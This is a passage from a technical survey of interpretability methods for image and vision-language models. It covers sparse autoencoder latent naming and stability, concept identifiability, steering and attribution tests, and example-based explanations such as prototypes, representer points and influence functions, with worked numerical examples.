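These sets needn't match one to one. In the paper's illustration, latents 1, 2 and 4 are active on every tiger, but latent 4 is also active on every car. Looking up "tiger" returns three latents, and looking up latent 4 returns two words. On this account, whether a latent is monosemantic depends on the vocabulary, since a single word would name latent 4 if English had one for "tiger or car".

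An invented case shows how two names can fit equally well even when the latent's images have an obvious common theme. A dataset contains 80 photographs of dogs, 20 of which are huskies. A latent is active on all 20 huskies, on 20 other dogs and on nothing else. The F1 score, which the paper also uses, measures how well two sets $A$ and $B$ match:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

| Name | Images it describes | Share of these that activate the latent | Share of the latent's images it describes | F1 |
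|---|---|---|---|---|
| "husky" | 20 | 100% | 50% | $40/60 = 0.67$ |
| "dog" | 80 | 50% | 100% | $80/120 = 0.67$ |

The score doesn't determine which name is better, and the naming methods could easily disagree. If the huskies activate the latent most strongly, a model given only the top ten images will probably name it "husky". Discover-then-Name will choose whichever word has the closer embedding, and if "husky" isn't in the vocabulary, it may well choose "dog". An analyst using an activation to infer what an image shows should prefer "dog", which is always correct. An analyst predicting whether the latent will activate should prefer "husky", since every husky activates it and only half of all dogs do.

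Similar cases are common in real SAEs. The researchers behind the geometric account examined 36 SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, using tokens grouped by their first letters. For each group, they found the most selective latent among those active on at least 70% of its tokens. They then compared 58,104 pairs of groups in which one contained the other, such as tokens starting with "w" and tokens starting with "wa". In 39% of pairs, both groups had the same latent. Only 0.8% of pairs had two latents nested in the same way as the groups.

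Single letters did little better, as the latent's set approximately matched the letter's in only 5% of cases. A latent for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to detect a "b" near the start of a token, not only at the start. A written rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. A name can therefore pass a reasonable-looking test and still be wrong about much of what activates the latent. These results concern spelling, and visual concepts might behave differently.

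The right unit to name may also be a combination of latents. In an experiment on image embeddings, the best single latent for the tench, a kind of fish, had an F1 of 0.446. The set of images that activated five chosen latents at once had an F1 of 0.768. Each latent activated on some images that weren't of tench, but many of those images didn't activate all five. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder with a ReLU. With Top-K, a single latent more often did best, because its activation already depends on how it ranks against the other latents.

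## Are discovered concepts stable, and does the model use them?

A latent can have an accurate name and still explain the model poorly. Suppose an SAE has a latent that responds only to snow. A second SAE trained on the same embeddings may lack it, so the latent may reflect one training run more than the model. Even if both SAEs learn it, the model may not use it when it answers "Clearing snow."

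### When can concepts provably be recovered?

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, ask when a discovery method is guaranteed to find the right concepts. They assume that a few known components, such as a bird's wing colour and beak length, generate every image. If $z$ lists the amounts of these components, the model's embedding is $e = Bz$, where the matrix $B$ mixes them together. A discovery method returns a matrix $M$ whose rows are concept directions. It identifies the components if it guarantees that

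$$Me = PSz$$

where $P$ only changes the order of the components and $S$ only changes their scale. Each discovered concept then corresponds to exactly one component.

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives this guarantee if the components are uncorrelated, have different variances, and lie at right angles to each other in the embedding space. Independent component analysis (ICA) doesn't require right angles, but the components must be statistically independent, and at most one can be normally distributed.

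Correlated concepts break both methods, because the methods look for a property that the true components don't have. In Leemann and colleagues' example, a classifier mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, since most of the jack-o'-lanterns it learned from had dark backgrounds. Suppose "pumpkin" and "darkness" each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. PCA returns these two concepts:

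- $(\text{pumpkin} + \text{darkness})/\sqrt{2}$, with a variance of 1.8
- $(\text{pumpkin} - \text{darkness})/\sqrt{2}$, with a variance of 0.2

The two components are uncorrelated, as PCA requires, but neither corresponds to "pumpkin" or "darkness". More data won't fix this, and an analyst can't tell from either component whether the darkness caused the mistake.

Leemann and colleagues' solution, disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA), separates concepts by which pixels they affect instead of how often they occur together. A bird's wing colour and head colour affect different pixels, even if the two colours usually match. DMA therefore looks for directions in the embedding whose gradients fall on separate pixels. For example, if an image has one wing pixel and one head pixel, its embedding might be two numbers whose gradients with respect to those pixels are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Half the sum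 of the two numbers has the gradient $(1, 0)$ and half their difference has $(0, 1)$, so DMA recovers wing colour and head colour regardless of their correlation.

A weaker version, independent mechanism analysis, requires only that the gradients be at right angles. It covers more kinds of data, but the mixed gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ also meet this requirement. Ruling them out requires that the relative sizes of the components' gradients differ between at least two images.

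The methods recover concepts less well in experiments than their guarantees suggest. Leemann and colleagues trained a classifier on computer-generated scenes and scored how closely the discovered concepts matched the true components one to one, with 1 as a perfect match. When the components were uncorrelated, ICA scored 0.65 and DMA 0.37. When floor and background colour were correlated, ICA fell to 0.31. DMA did better at 0.39, but was still far from recovering the components.

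These theorems also don't cover SAEs, because they assume there are as many concepts as embedding dimensions, while an SAE's dictionary usually has many more entries. DMA would also work poorly for many of the concepts a VLM uses, such as "ownership", which don't correspond to specific pixels.

### Same data, different latents

Without a guarantee, we can still check whether two runs agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same language model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They matched latents between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

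Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on the small model Pythia-160M from different random seeds, shared only 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%. As more SAEs were trained, the share of latents found in at least one other SAE rose slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the others.

Many of these unshared latents were still readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it activates, but its cosine similarity to the latent matched to it in the other SAE was only 0.10. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, so readability is weak evidence of stability.

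The overlap also depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with the older penalty on the sum of the latents' sizes overlapped more than Top-K SAEs did.

When a latent has no match in another run, that run may still represent the concept but divide it differently. One run might have a "dog" latent where another has separate latents for huskies, terriers and poodles. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the embedding space but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses. On this view, finding a "husky" latent shows that the embeddings distinguish huskies, but not that the model uses "husky" as a single feature.

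Their evidence comes only from language models. For a dual encoder, the best comparison is Papadimitriou and colleagues' retrained SigLIP2 SAEs, in which the most active latents matched well across training runs and rare ones matched much less well. An explanation that relies on common latents is therefore fairly safe, but one that relies on a rare latent should be checked against a second training run.

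### Building directions from real data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, suggest that SAEs are unstable because their dictionary directions can point anywhere, including places where there is no data. They restrict each direction to a weighted average of real embeddings. The full set of embeddings is too large for this, at about 250 million image patches for DINOv2, so they first summarise it with 32,000 cluster centres from K-means. If $C$ holds these centres, the dictionary is

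$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that sum to 1. The correction $\Lambda$, which has a fixed size limit, lets a direction move slightly beyond the averages.

For example, suppose the centres are $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the direction $(0.9, 0.3)$. An ordinary SAE could learn the direction $(0.6, -0.8)$, but no weighted average of these centres can equal it, because their second coordinates are all zero or more.

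To measure stability, the researchers trained each method four times with different seeds, matched the directions, and averaged their cosines. These are the results for DINOv2:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| SAE with a penalty on the latents' sizes | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

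The archetypal SAE was as stable as the older factorisation and reconstructed the embeddings about as well as the Top-K SAE. Fel, Lubana and colleagues interpret a stability near 0.5 to mean that about half the concepts are replaced in a new run. An average of 0.5 could also mean that every direction had moved by 60 degrees, though Paulo and Belrose found two groups of latents, one well matched and one not.

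Part of the improvement may come from a shared starting point. In the published pseudocode, every direction starts at one of the cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary.

A stable dictionary can still be wrong, since PCA returns the same mixtures of "pumpkin" and "darkness" every time. The researchers also tested the archetypal SAE on collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, and checked whether some latent could detect each object. On SigLIP's image embeddings, accuracy rose from 83% with a Top-K SAE to 96%. This is a larger improvement than it seems, because always answering "absent" would be right between 56% and 80% of the time. However, the collages are much simpler than photographs, and the dictionary had one entry per object, which isn't possible to arrange for a real model.

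### Concepts with more than one dimension

All of these methods represent a concept as a single direction, along which it can only be stronger or weaker. This works for "more snow", but it is awkward for the orientation of a curve, which can turn through a full circle. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, give each concept a small group of directions, called a block, and rebuild an embedding from a few active blocks:

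$$x \approx \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

Here $S$ is the set of active blocks, $D_g$ holds the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ is now a short vector. Its length shows how strongly the concept is present, and its position within the block shows which version of the concept it is. For example, a block for curves could have the code $(3\cos\theta,\ 3\sin\theta)$, which has length 3 and whose angle $\theta$ gives the curve's orientation. This method is called a block-sparse featurizer.

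The first test of the method used artificial embeddings made by adding up points from known circles, spheres and similar shapes. Single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, while single latents of a Top-K SAE recovered about 53%. The embeddings were built to satisfy the method's assumptions, so this result confirms that the method works when those assumptions are true.

On the vision model DINOv3, the researchers measured how many bits it takes to transmit an embedding at a fixed accuracy. It took the fewest bits when directions were grouped into blocks of two to four dimensions. Some of this reduction comes from specifying which blocks are active instead of which individual directions are. Choosing 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, whereas choosing 30 active directions out of 3,000 takes about 239. When the researchers allowed blocks of up to 16 dimensions,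 the average block still used only about three.

The researchers also examined InceptionV1, an older image classifier with well-known curve-detecting neurons. Each neuron and each SAE latent responds to a narrow range of orientations, while a single block responded to all the orientations. In DINOv3, another block tracked the brightness of computer-generated objects as they moved a simulated sun around the objects.

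If many concepts have this form, an SAE splits each one into pieces. This could also explain part of the instability between runs, a possibility Paulo and Belrose raise too. Suppose one SAE covers a circle with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300. Both capture the same concept and can represent every point on the circle. But each latent is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared.

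It is less clear that each block is a single concept. One block in DINOv3 changes smoothly from cabbage to cauliflower. This could be one vegetable concept with internal variation, or two related concepts that share a block because the method allowed it. The average of three dimensions doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. DINOv3 also learned from images alone, so the results don't show that a VLM's more abstract concepts have several dimensions.

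### Reading the neurons directly

Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Structuring Sparsity*, questions whether a learned dictionary is needed. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because many individual neurons seemed polysemantic, responding to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones, so a method such as an SAE is needed to separate them.

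In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata proposed as a working hypothesis that this explanation is mostly wrong. He argues that neurons are already the network's readable parts, and that most of those that seem to mix concepts developed gradually from simpler detectors. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its examples look unrelated unless one knows this history.

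His main evidence is a retrained InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99% to 100% were after he improved the architecture, keeping the model size and training data the same. He also reconsiders a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019, which seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons. If this were superposition, later neurons would have to recover the car feature from that combination, but he found none that did.

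Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of its neuron poles (apparently a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% aren't yet understood. By contrast, in a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

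If he is right, an SAE is often unnecessary, and skipping it avoids the problem of variation between SAE runs, because a trained model's neurons don't change between analyses. The neurons are also part of the model's computation, whereas an SAE's latents belong to a second network. But an analyst would still have to show that a particular neuron affected a particular answer.

The hypothesis needs more evidence than an informal essay can give. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak activations are counted and what counts as a single job. The latent that fits "husky" and "dog" equally well raised the same difficulty, but it is greater here because a history of growth can make almost any two meanings look related. The retrained InceptionV1 shows that polysemantic neurons are avoidable in that model, but it doesn't show that existing VLMs avoid them. In Rao and colleagues'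 user study, people found SAE latents more consistent than CLIP's neurons, but the neurons tested were entries of CLIP's output embedding and may not be comparable to neurons in its inner layers.

The curve detectors also show that a neuron can be easy to interpret and still represent only part of a concept. Each one responds clearly to its own range of orientations, as Cammarata would expect, but only the group as a whole covers all orientations.

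### Removing, steering and attributing

Whether the model uses a concept is a question about cause and effect. Let $z_j$ be the strength of latent $j$ in an embedding $x$, and $d_j$ its dictionary direction. Ablation removes the latent, and steering sets it to a chosen value $c$:

$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - z_j d_j, \qquad x_{\text{steered}} = x + (c - z_j)\,d_j$$

The rest of the network then runs on the changed embedding. If the output changes, the model is sensitive to that direction.

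For example, in the toy SAE for the astronaut, the embedding was $(1.2,\ 2.3,\ 0.7)$, and the "ski pants" latent had strength 1 and direction $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$. If the score for "shovel" is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates with weights $(0.5,\ 1,\ 0.5)$, it equals 3.25. Removing "ski pants" leaves $(1.2,\ 1.7,\ -0.1)$ and lowers the score to 2.25, so the latent contributed 1.0.

Some experiments instead replace $x$ with the SAE's reconstruction, minus the latent. Here that would give $(1.2,\ 1.6,\ 0)$ and a score of 2.20. The extra drop of 0.05 comes from the part of the embedding that the SAE failed to reconstruct, not from ski pants. This part can be large in a real model, so *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, distinguishes edits that keep it from edits that discard it.

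Ablating thousands of latents one at a time is slow, but attribution estimates all their effects at once. The estimate $R_j$ for latent $j$ is its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, the same relevance measure that can select examples. For "ski pants" this is $1 \times (0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5) = 1.0$, which equals the effect of ablation because the score is a weighted sum. In a nonlinear network, $R_j$ only approximates that effect.

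These tests can err in both directions. A concept that the model uses can seem irrelevant if another concept can replace it. Suppose a model's "barn" score is the sum of "red walls" and "silo", capped at 1, and both have a strength of 1. Removing either one leaves the score at 1, and the gradient with respect to each is zero, but removing both lowers the score to 0.

The opposite error, concluding that a model uses a concept when it doesn't, is harder to notice. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Makelov and colleagues in which an edited direction had two parts, one that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output and one that could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed information from the first part to the second, which changed the answer through a route the model didn't ordinarily use. Similarly, when Pach and colleagues steered a latent,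 LLaVA wrote a love poem about pencils, which shows that the latent can change what LLaVA writes but not that LLaVA uses it when nobody is steering.

### Does steering one concept leave the others alone?

A useful concept should also be separate from others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025). They generated about 382,000 sentences labelled for four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area), then trained several kinds of SAE on embeddings from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

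The SAEs did well on correlational measures. Most latents predicted only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover all four concepts from the codes. The main flaw was that concepts were split across latents, so it generally took about 10 latents to predict a concept as well as possible.

The researchers then steered the latent most correlated with each concept and measured what changed, using classifiers on the model's last layer. They defined selectivity as

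$$\frac{\text{size of the effect on the intended concept}}{\text{sum of the sizes of the effects on the other concepts}}$$

For Gemma-2-2B, the average selectivity was 0.25 with a ReLU SAE and 0.45 with a Top-K SAE when the training data had little correlation between concepts. A score of 0.25 means that the side effects together were four times as large as the intended effect, although the intended concept may still have changed more than any other single concept. An analyst who steered "positive sentiment" and saw a different answer couldn't be sure that sentiment was the reason.

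Steering two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the latents didn't interfere with each other. This makes it more surprising that a single latent affects more than one concept. Suppose one latent raises "science" by 2 and "past tense" by 1, and another raises "past tense" by 2 and "science" by 0.5. Each latent affects both concepts, and steering both raises "science" by 2.5 and "past tense" by 3.

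The study shows that a latent can respond to one concept and change several. The main experiment may have made these side effects worse by setting each latent to five times its highest normal activation. All four concepts are linguistic, but the problem doesn't seem specific to text. Supervised classifiers were also much better than SAEs at detecting the four concepts, so someone who already knows which concept to test has little reason to start with an SAE.

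### Unexpected reliance in CLIP

SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to test. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) combined attribution with an SAE of 30,000 latents trained on CLIP's image encoder. The output $y$ was the similarity between an image and a text such as "crane". To check the attributions, they removed latents in order of attributed importance, starting with the most important. Similarity fell faster than when they ranked the latents by activation or by how well each direction matched the text in general.

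Most of the SAE's latents were hard to interpret, but those with higher activations tended to be clearer, with a correlation of 0.75. Strongly active latents also tend to contribute more to CLIP's output, so the latents that matter most to the output tend to be the easiest to interpret.

To find mistakes, the researchers first recorded how much each latent usually contributes on correct images of a class. They then looked at images from outside the class that CLIP nevertheless matched to its name, and flagged any latent whose contribution was unusually high:

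$$\frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j} > 3$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the latent's usual contribution. With 64 active latents per image, chance alone could flag about one image in twelve even if contributions followed a bell curve, so someone has to inspect the results. The researchers did this by hand and found over 220 failures of four kinds:

- words with two meanings, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine
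- compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat"
- text written in the image
- objects or backgrounds that often accompany the class

In their most convincing case, the researchers trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images. One of the SAE latents that most influenced the classifier responded to a red hue in the background and counted as evidence against melanoma. When the researchers added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on other images rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. This test doesn't depend on the SAE being right, because it changed the images rather than the latents.

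The researchers used this finding to repair the classifier, retraining it while randomly varying the red-hue direction so that red hue became a less reliable clue. After retraining, adding red reduced accuracy on melanomas by 5 percentage points instead of 21.

The method covers only CLIP's final layer. A second CLIP model labels the latents, so both models could make the same mistake. The method also explains only how the image matches a text, not how a generative VLM would use the same embedding.

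### Contributions that add up

All of these attributions are estimated from outside the model. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) instead build a classifier whose concept contributions sum exactly to its output. They place an SAE inside the network and pass only its reconstruction of the embedding to the later layers, so anything the SAE fails to reconstruct cannot affect the output.

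The network also needs special layers, called B-cos layers. An ordinary layer adds a constant bias, which belongs to no concept. A B-cos layer has no biases, and it multiplies each weighted sum by a power of the cosine between the weights and the input. For one neuron with weights $w$ of length 1 and the common setting $B = 2$, the output is

$$|\cos(w, u)|\;(w \cdot u)$$

For any given input, the cosine is just a number, so the layer acts like an ordinary weighted sum. A stack of such layers does too. The score for class $c$ is therefore a sum over concepts,

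$$y_c = \sum_k \tilde{w}_{k}(u)\,u_k$$

where $u_k$ is the activation of concept $k$ and $\tilde{w}_k(u)$ is its weight for this particular input. (The full version also sums over image positions.) In one image of a school bus, the concept "yellow" contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" score. The researchers can trace each concept back to the pixels in the same way.

It is an advantage that the contributions add up exactly to the output, but a concept's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a neuron has weights $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ for "yellow" and "wheel", with activations of 3 and 4. The cosine between weights and activations is 1, so the output is the full weighted sum, $1.8 + 3.2 = 5$. Without "wheel", the weighted sum is 1.8, but the cosine falls to 0.6 and the output is 1.08. The output drops by 3.92, although "wheel" contributed only 3.2. Removing one concept also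 changes the effective weight of the other, so measuring the effect of removal still requires an ablation.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that their classifier remains competitive on ImageNet and that people found its concepts easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. But FaCT only explains networks built this way, so it can't be added to an ordinary CLIP or LLaVA, whose layers have biases and other operations that don't divide neatly among concepts. Some of the same researchers have since developed a concept model for vision models trained on image-text pairs. The idw press release *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026) describes it as an added layer that translates each image patch into labelled concepts.

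## What does it mean to explain a prediction by pointing to an example?

A list of concept contributions, even an exact one, doesn't show which data taught the model to rely on "yellow" or "ski pants". Examples sometimes can, but the same photograph can stand for quite different claims. Suppose a classifier labels the astronaut "shovel", and the explanation is a photograph of a man clearing his driveway. It could mean any of these:

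- Similarity: the classifier represents the astronaut much as it represents this photograph.
- Typicality: this photograph is typical of the class "shovel".
- Training: the classifier answers "shovel" because it trained on this photograph.

A test image can support the similarity claim or the typicality claim, but not the training claim, because the model didn't train on that image. A training image could support all three, but each claim needs its own evidence.

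### Nearest neighbours

Similarity is the easiest claim to check. Run the query $x$ and each candidate $x'$ through the model, take their embeddings $h$ at some layer, and rank the candidates by distance or by cosine:

$$d(x, x') = \|h(x) - h(x')\|_2, \qquad \cos(x, x') = \frac{h(x) \cdot h(x')}{\|h(x)\|\,\|h(x')\|}$$

Comparing raw pixels to find similar examples ignores the model. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a measure of relevance has this problem. It ranks the training examples by relevance to a query, once with a trained model and once with a randomly initialised one. If the two rankings agree, the measure ignores what the model has learned. Distances between raw inputs fail automatically, since the rankings are identical. Distances in the last hidden layer passed, but distances over all hidden layers together failed,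 with rank correlations above 0.7 on some datasets. This is probably because the early layers of even a random network preserve much of the input.

They also checked how often the top-ranked example belonged to the class the model predicted for the query. The rate averaged 89% for cosine similarity in the last hidden layer and 67% for raw inputs. When the classes differ, the explanation amounts to "this is a cat because it resembles this dog", which will confuse most readers even if it accurately describes what is nearby in the embedding space.

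Poché and colleagues warn that a reader who sees two red, round objects may assume that the colour matters when the model relies on the shape. They also point out that where training data is sparse, the nearest example may be far away. A search for the nearest example always returns something, even if the input shows an astronaut and the collection contains only garden tools, so it helps to report the distance along with the picture.

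Neighbours are a more trustworthy explanation when the classifier uses them to make its prediction. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built a classifier that finds the 20 training images nearest to the query in ResNet-50's embedding space and picks the most common class among them. It was right on 74.8% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. It classified an ibex on a mountain as a parachute because the neighbours were parachutes against a similar blue sky with clouds. The same neighbours might not explain ResNet-50's own prediction, because ResNet-50 multiplies the embedding by learned weights and never looks up a neighbour.

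To reduce the effect of backgrounds, Nguyen and colleagues take the 50 nearest images and re-rank them by their five best pairs of matching patches. One version of this classifier labels the ibex correctly. The marked patches show which parts of the two pictures matched, but not whether they matched in colour or shape.

Even here, a training image contributes more than its vote, because it also helped to train the network that produces the embeddings. Deleting one of the 20 neighbours from the collection replaces one vote but doesn't undo the image's effect on the network.

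### Prototypes chosen afterwards and prototypes built in

Prototypes support the typicality claim. One way to choose them after training is a clustering method called k-medoids, which resembles the K-means step in ACE except that every cluster centre has to be a real example. For $m$ prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_m$, it minimises

$$\sum_i \min_j \|h(x_i) - h(p_j)\|$$

which is the total distance from each example to its nearest prototype. With pixels in place of $h$, the prototypes would describe the dataset and not the model. As in CRAFT, the examples $x_i$ should be the images that the model labelled "shovel", rightly or wrongly.

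Prototypes usually come with criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. Neither depends on the query. The images of the astronaut and of an ordinary garden spade would get the same set of typical shovels, so the explanation describes the class and may have little to do with why the model put either image in it.

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) builds prototypes into the classifier instead. Its network, ProtoPNet, has 10 prototypes for each of 200 bird species and classifies a photograph in three steps.

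1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of embeddings, one per patch.
2. The network compares each prototype $p_j$ with all 49 patch embeddings $z$ and keeps the best match:
$$g_j = \max_z\ \log\frac{\|z - p_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z - p_j\|^2 + \epsilon}$$
Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect.
3. Each species' score is a weighted sum of these similarities. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other.

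In the paper's example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 on a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 on a prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's head. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

During training, two extra penalties pull each image toward a prototype of its own species and push it away from those of other species. The researchers then replace each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from the training images of the same species. Every prototype is then exactly the network's embedding of a real patch, which the reader can look at.

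Deleting a medoid from k-medoids changes only what the reader sees, but deleting a prototype from ProtoPNet changes the classifier's scores. Deleting the sparrow's head, for example, lowers the sparrow's score by 3.954 times that prototype's weight. Because its prototypes are part of the classifier, ProtoPNet, like FaCT, can't explain an existing classifier.

Even a built-in prototype doesn't show that the prediction depended on having that example in the training set. Without that one sparrow photograph, the network would probably have adopted a similar head from another, and the prediction might well have been the same. The reader also sees two matching heads but still can't tell whether colour or shape makes them match. To address this, the method in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), as Poché and colleagues describe it,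 alters properties such as hue or shape in the image and measures how much the similarity score changes.

### Writing an output as a sum over training examples

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, connect an output to the training data without requiring prototypes. Let $f_i$ be the embedding of training example $i$ just before the last layer, and $W$ the last layer's weights, so that the class scores are $s_i = W f_i$. Suppose that training included a penalty $\lambda\|W\|^2$ on the size of those weights and reached a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The gradient of the loss and the gradient of the penalty must then cancel:

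$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_i} f_i^{\top} + 2\lambda W = 0$$

Solving for $W$ shows that the weights are themselves a weighted sum of training embeddings. The scores of a query with embedding $f_t$ are therefore

$$s_t = W f_t = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(f_i \cdot f_t), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_i}$$

Each term is the similarity between a training example and the query, multiplied by a weight that depends on how badly the model fits that example. With the usual classification loss, the weight for class $c$ is $(1 - p)/(2\lambda n)$ if the example's label is $c$ and $-p/(2\lambda n)$ if it isn't, where $p$ is the model's predicted probability of $c$ for that example.

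In an invented example, $2\lambda n = 1$ and the score is for "deer". A deer photograph with a deer probability of 0.6 has a weight of 0.4. If its similarity to the query is 5, it adds 2.0 to the score. An antelope photograph with a deer probability of 0.3 and a similarity of 4 subtracts 1.2. A deer photograph with a deer probability of 1 adds nothing, however similar it is to the query.

The negative terms, which Yeh and colleagues call inhibitory, can be more informative than the positive ones. Their classifier of animal photographs misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory examples for "antelope". Those four images contained antelopes but were labeled as other animals in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. The model had apparently learned from these labels to suppress "antelope"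 when small antelopes appear with other large objects.

Each term in the representer sum is one training example's share of the existing model's output. It doesn't estimate how the output would change if the model were retrained without that example. These can differ even in a model that just predicts the mean of its training data. If the data are 2, 4 and 9, the model predicts 5, which is the sum of $2/3$, $4/3$ and $9/3$, so 9 contributes 3. Retraining without 9 gives a prediction of 3, a drop of only 2, because the weights of the remaining numbers rise from a third to a half.

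Few existing models meet these conditions exactly, so Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the original model's outputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the refitted outputs correlated almost perfectly with the originals. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that one could consider the method intrinsic rather than post-hoc, because it depends on a regularised last layer. The same survey objects that the method uses only the final layer's embeddings. If training on a photograph helped an earlier layer detect antlers, the sum leaves out that influence.

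### The influence function

The training claim is about what would have happened without an example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate this without retraining, using a technique from the statistics of the 1970s. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples. If example $z$ gets slightly more weight, the best parameters shift at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$. Removing $z$ means changing its weight by $-1/n$, so

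$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$ shows how the loss on $z$ changes with each parameter. $H$ is the curvature, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Where the curvature is high, the rest of the data holds the parameters firmly in place and the removal moves them little. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the effect on that example:

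$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

A positive result means the loss would rise without $z$, so training on $z$ helped. Papers use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang's own score measures how giving an example more weight changes the loss, so helpful examples have negative scores. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), an example has a positive score if removing it would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

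The model that predicts a mean is small enough to check by hand. Let the loss on a number $y$ be $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$. The average loss over 2, 4 and 9 is lowest at $\hat\theta = 5$. The gradient for 9 is $5 - 9 = -4$, and the second derivative is 1 for every number, so $H = 1$. The estimated effect of removing 9 is

$$\frac{1}{3} \times 1 \times (-4) = -1.33$$

but retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3, a change of −2. The estimate has the right sign and only two thirds of the right size.

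The error comes from the curvature. The formula uses the curvature of all three examples, including the one that is leaving. Without 9, only two of the three terms remain, so the curvature falls from 1 to $2/3$, and

$$\frac{-1.33}{2/3} = -2$$

which is exactly right. Koh and Liang's derivation contains this correction at an intermediate step and then drops it, because it is negligible when the change in weight is tiny. For a mean of $n$ numbers the estimate is too small by a factor of $(n-1)/n$, which is a third off with three numbers and a thousandth off with a thousand. A large dataset doesn't always help this much, though. In a model with many parameters, a single unusual example can supply most of the curvature in some direction.

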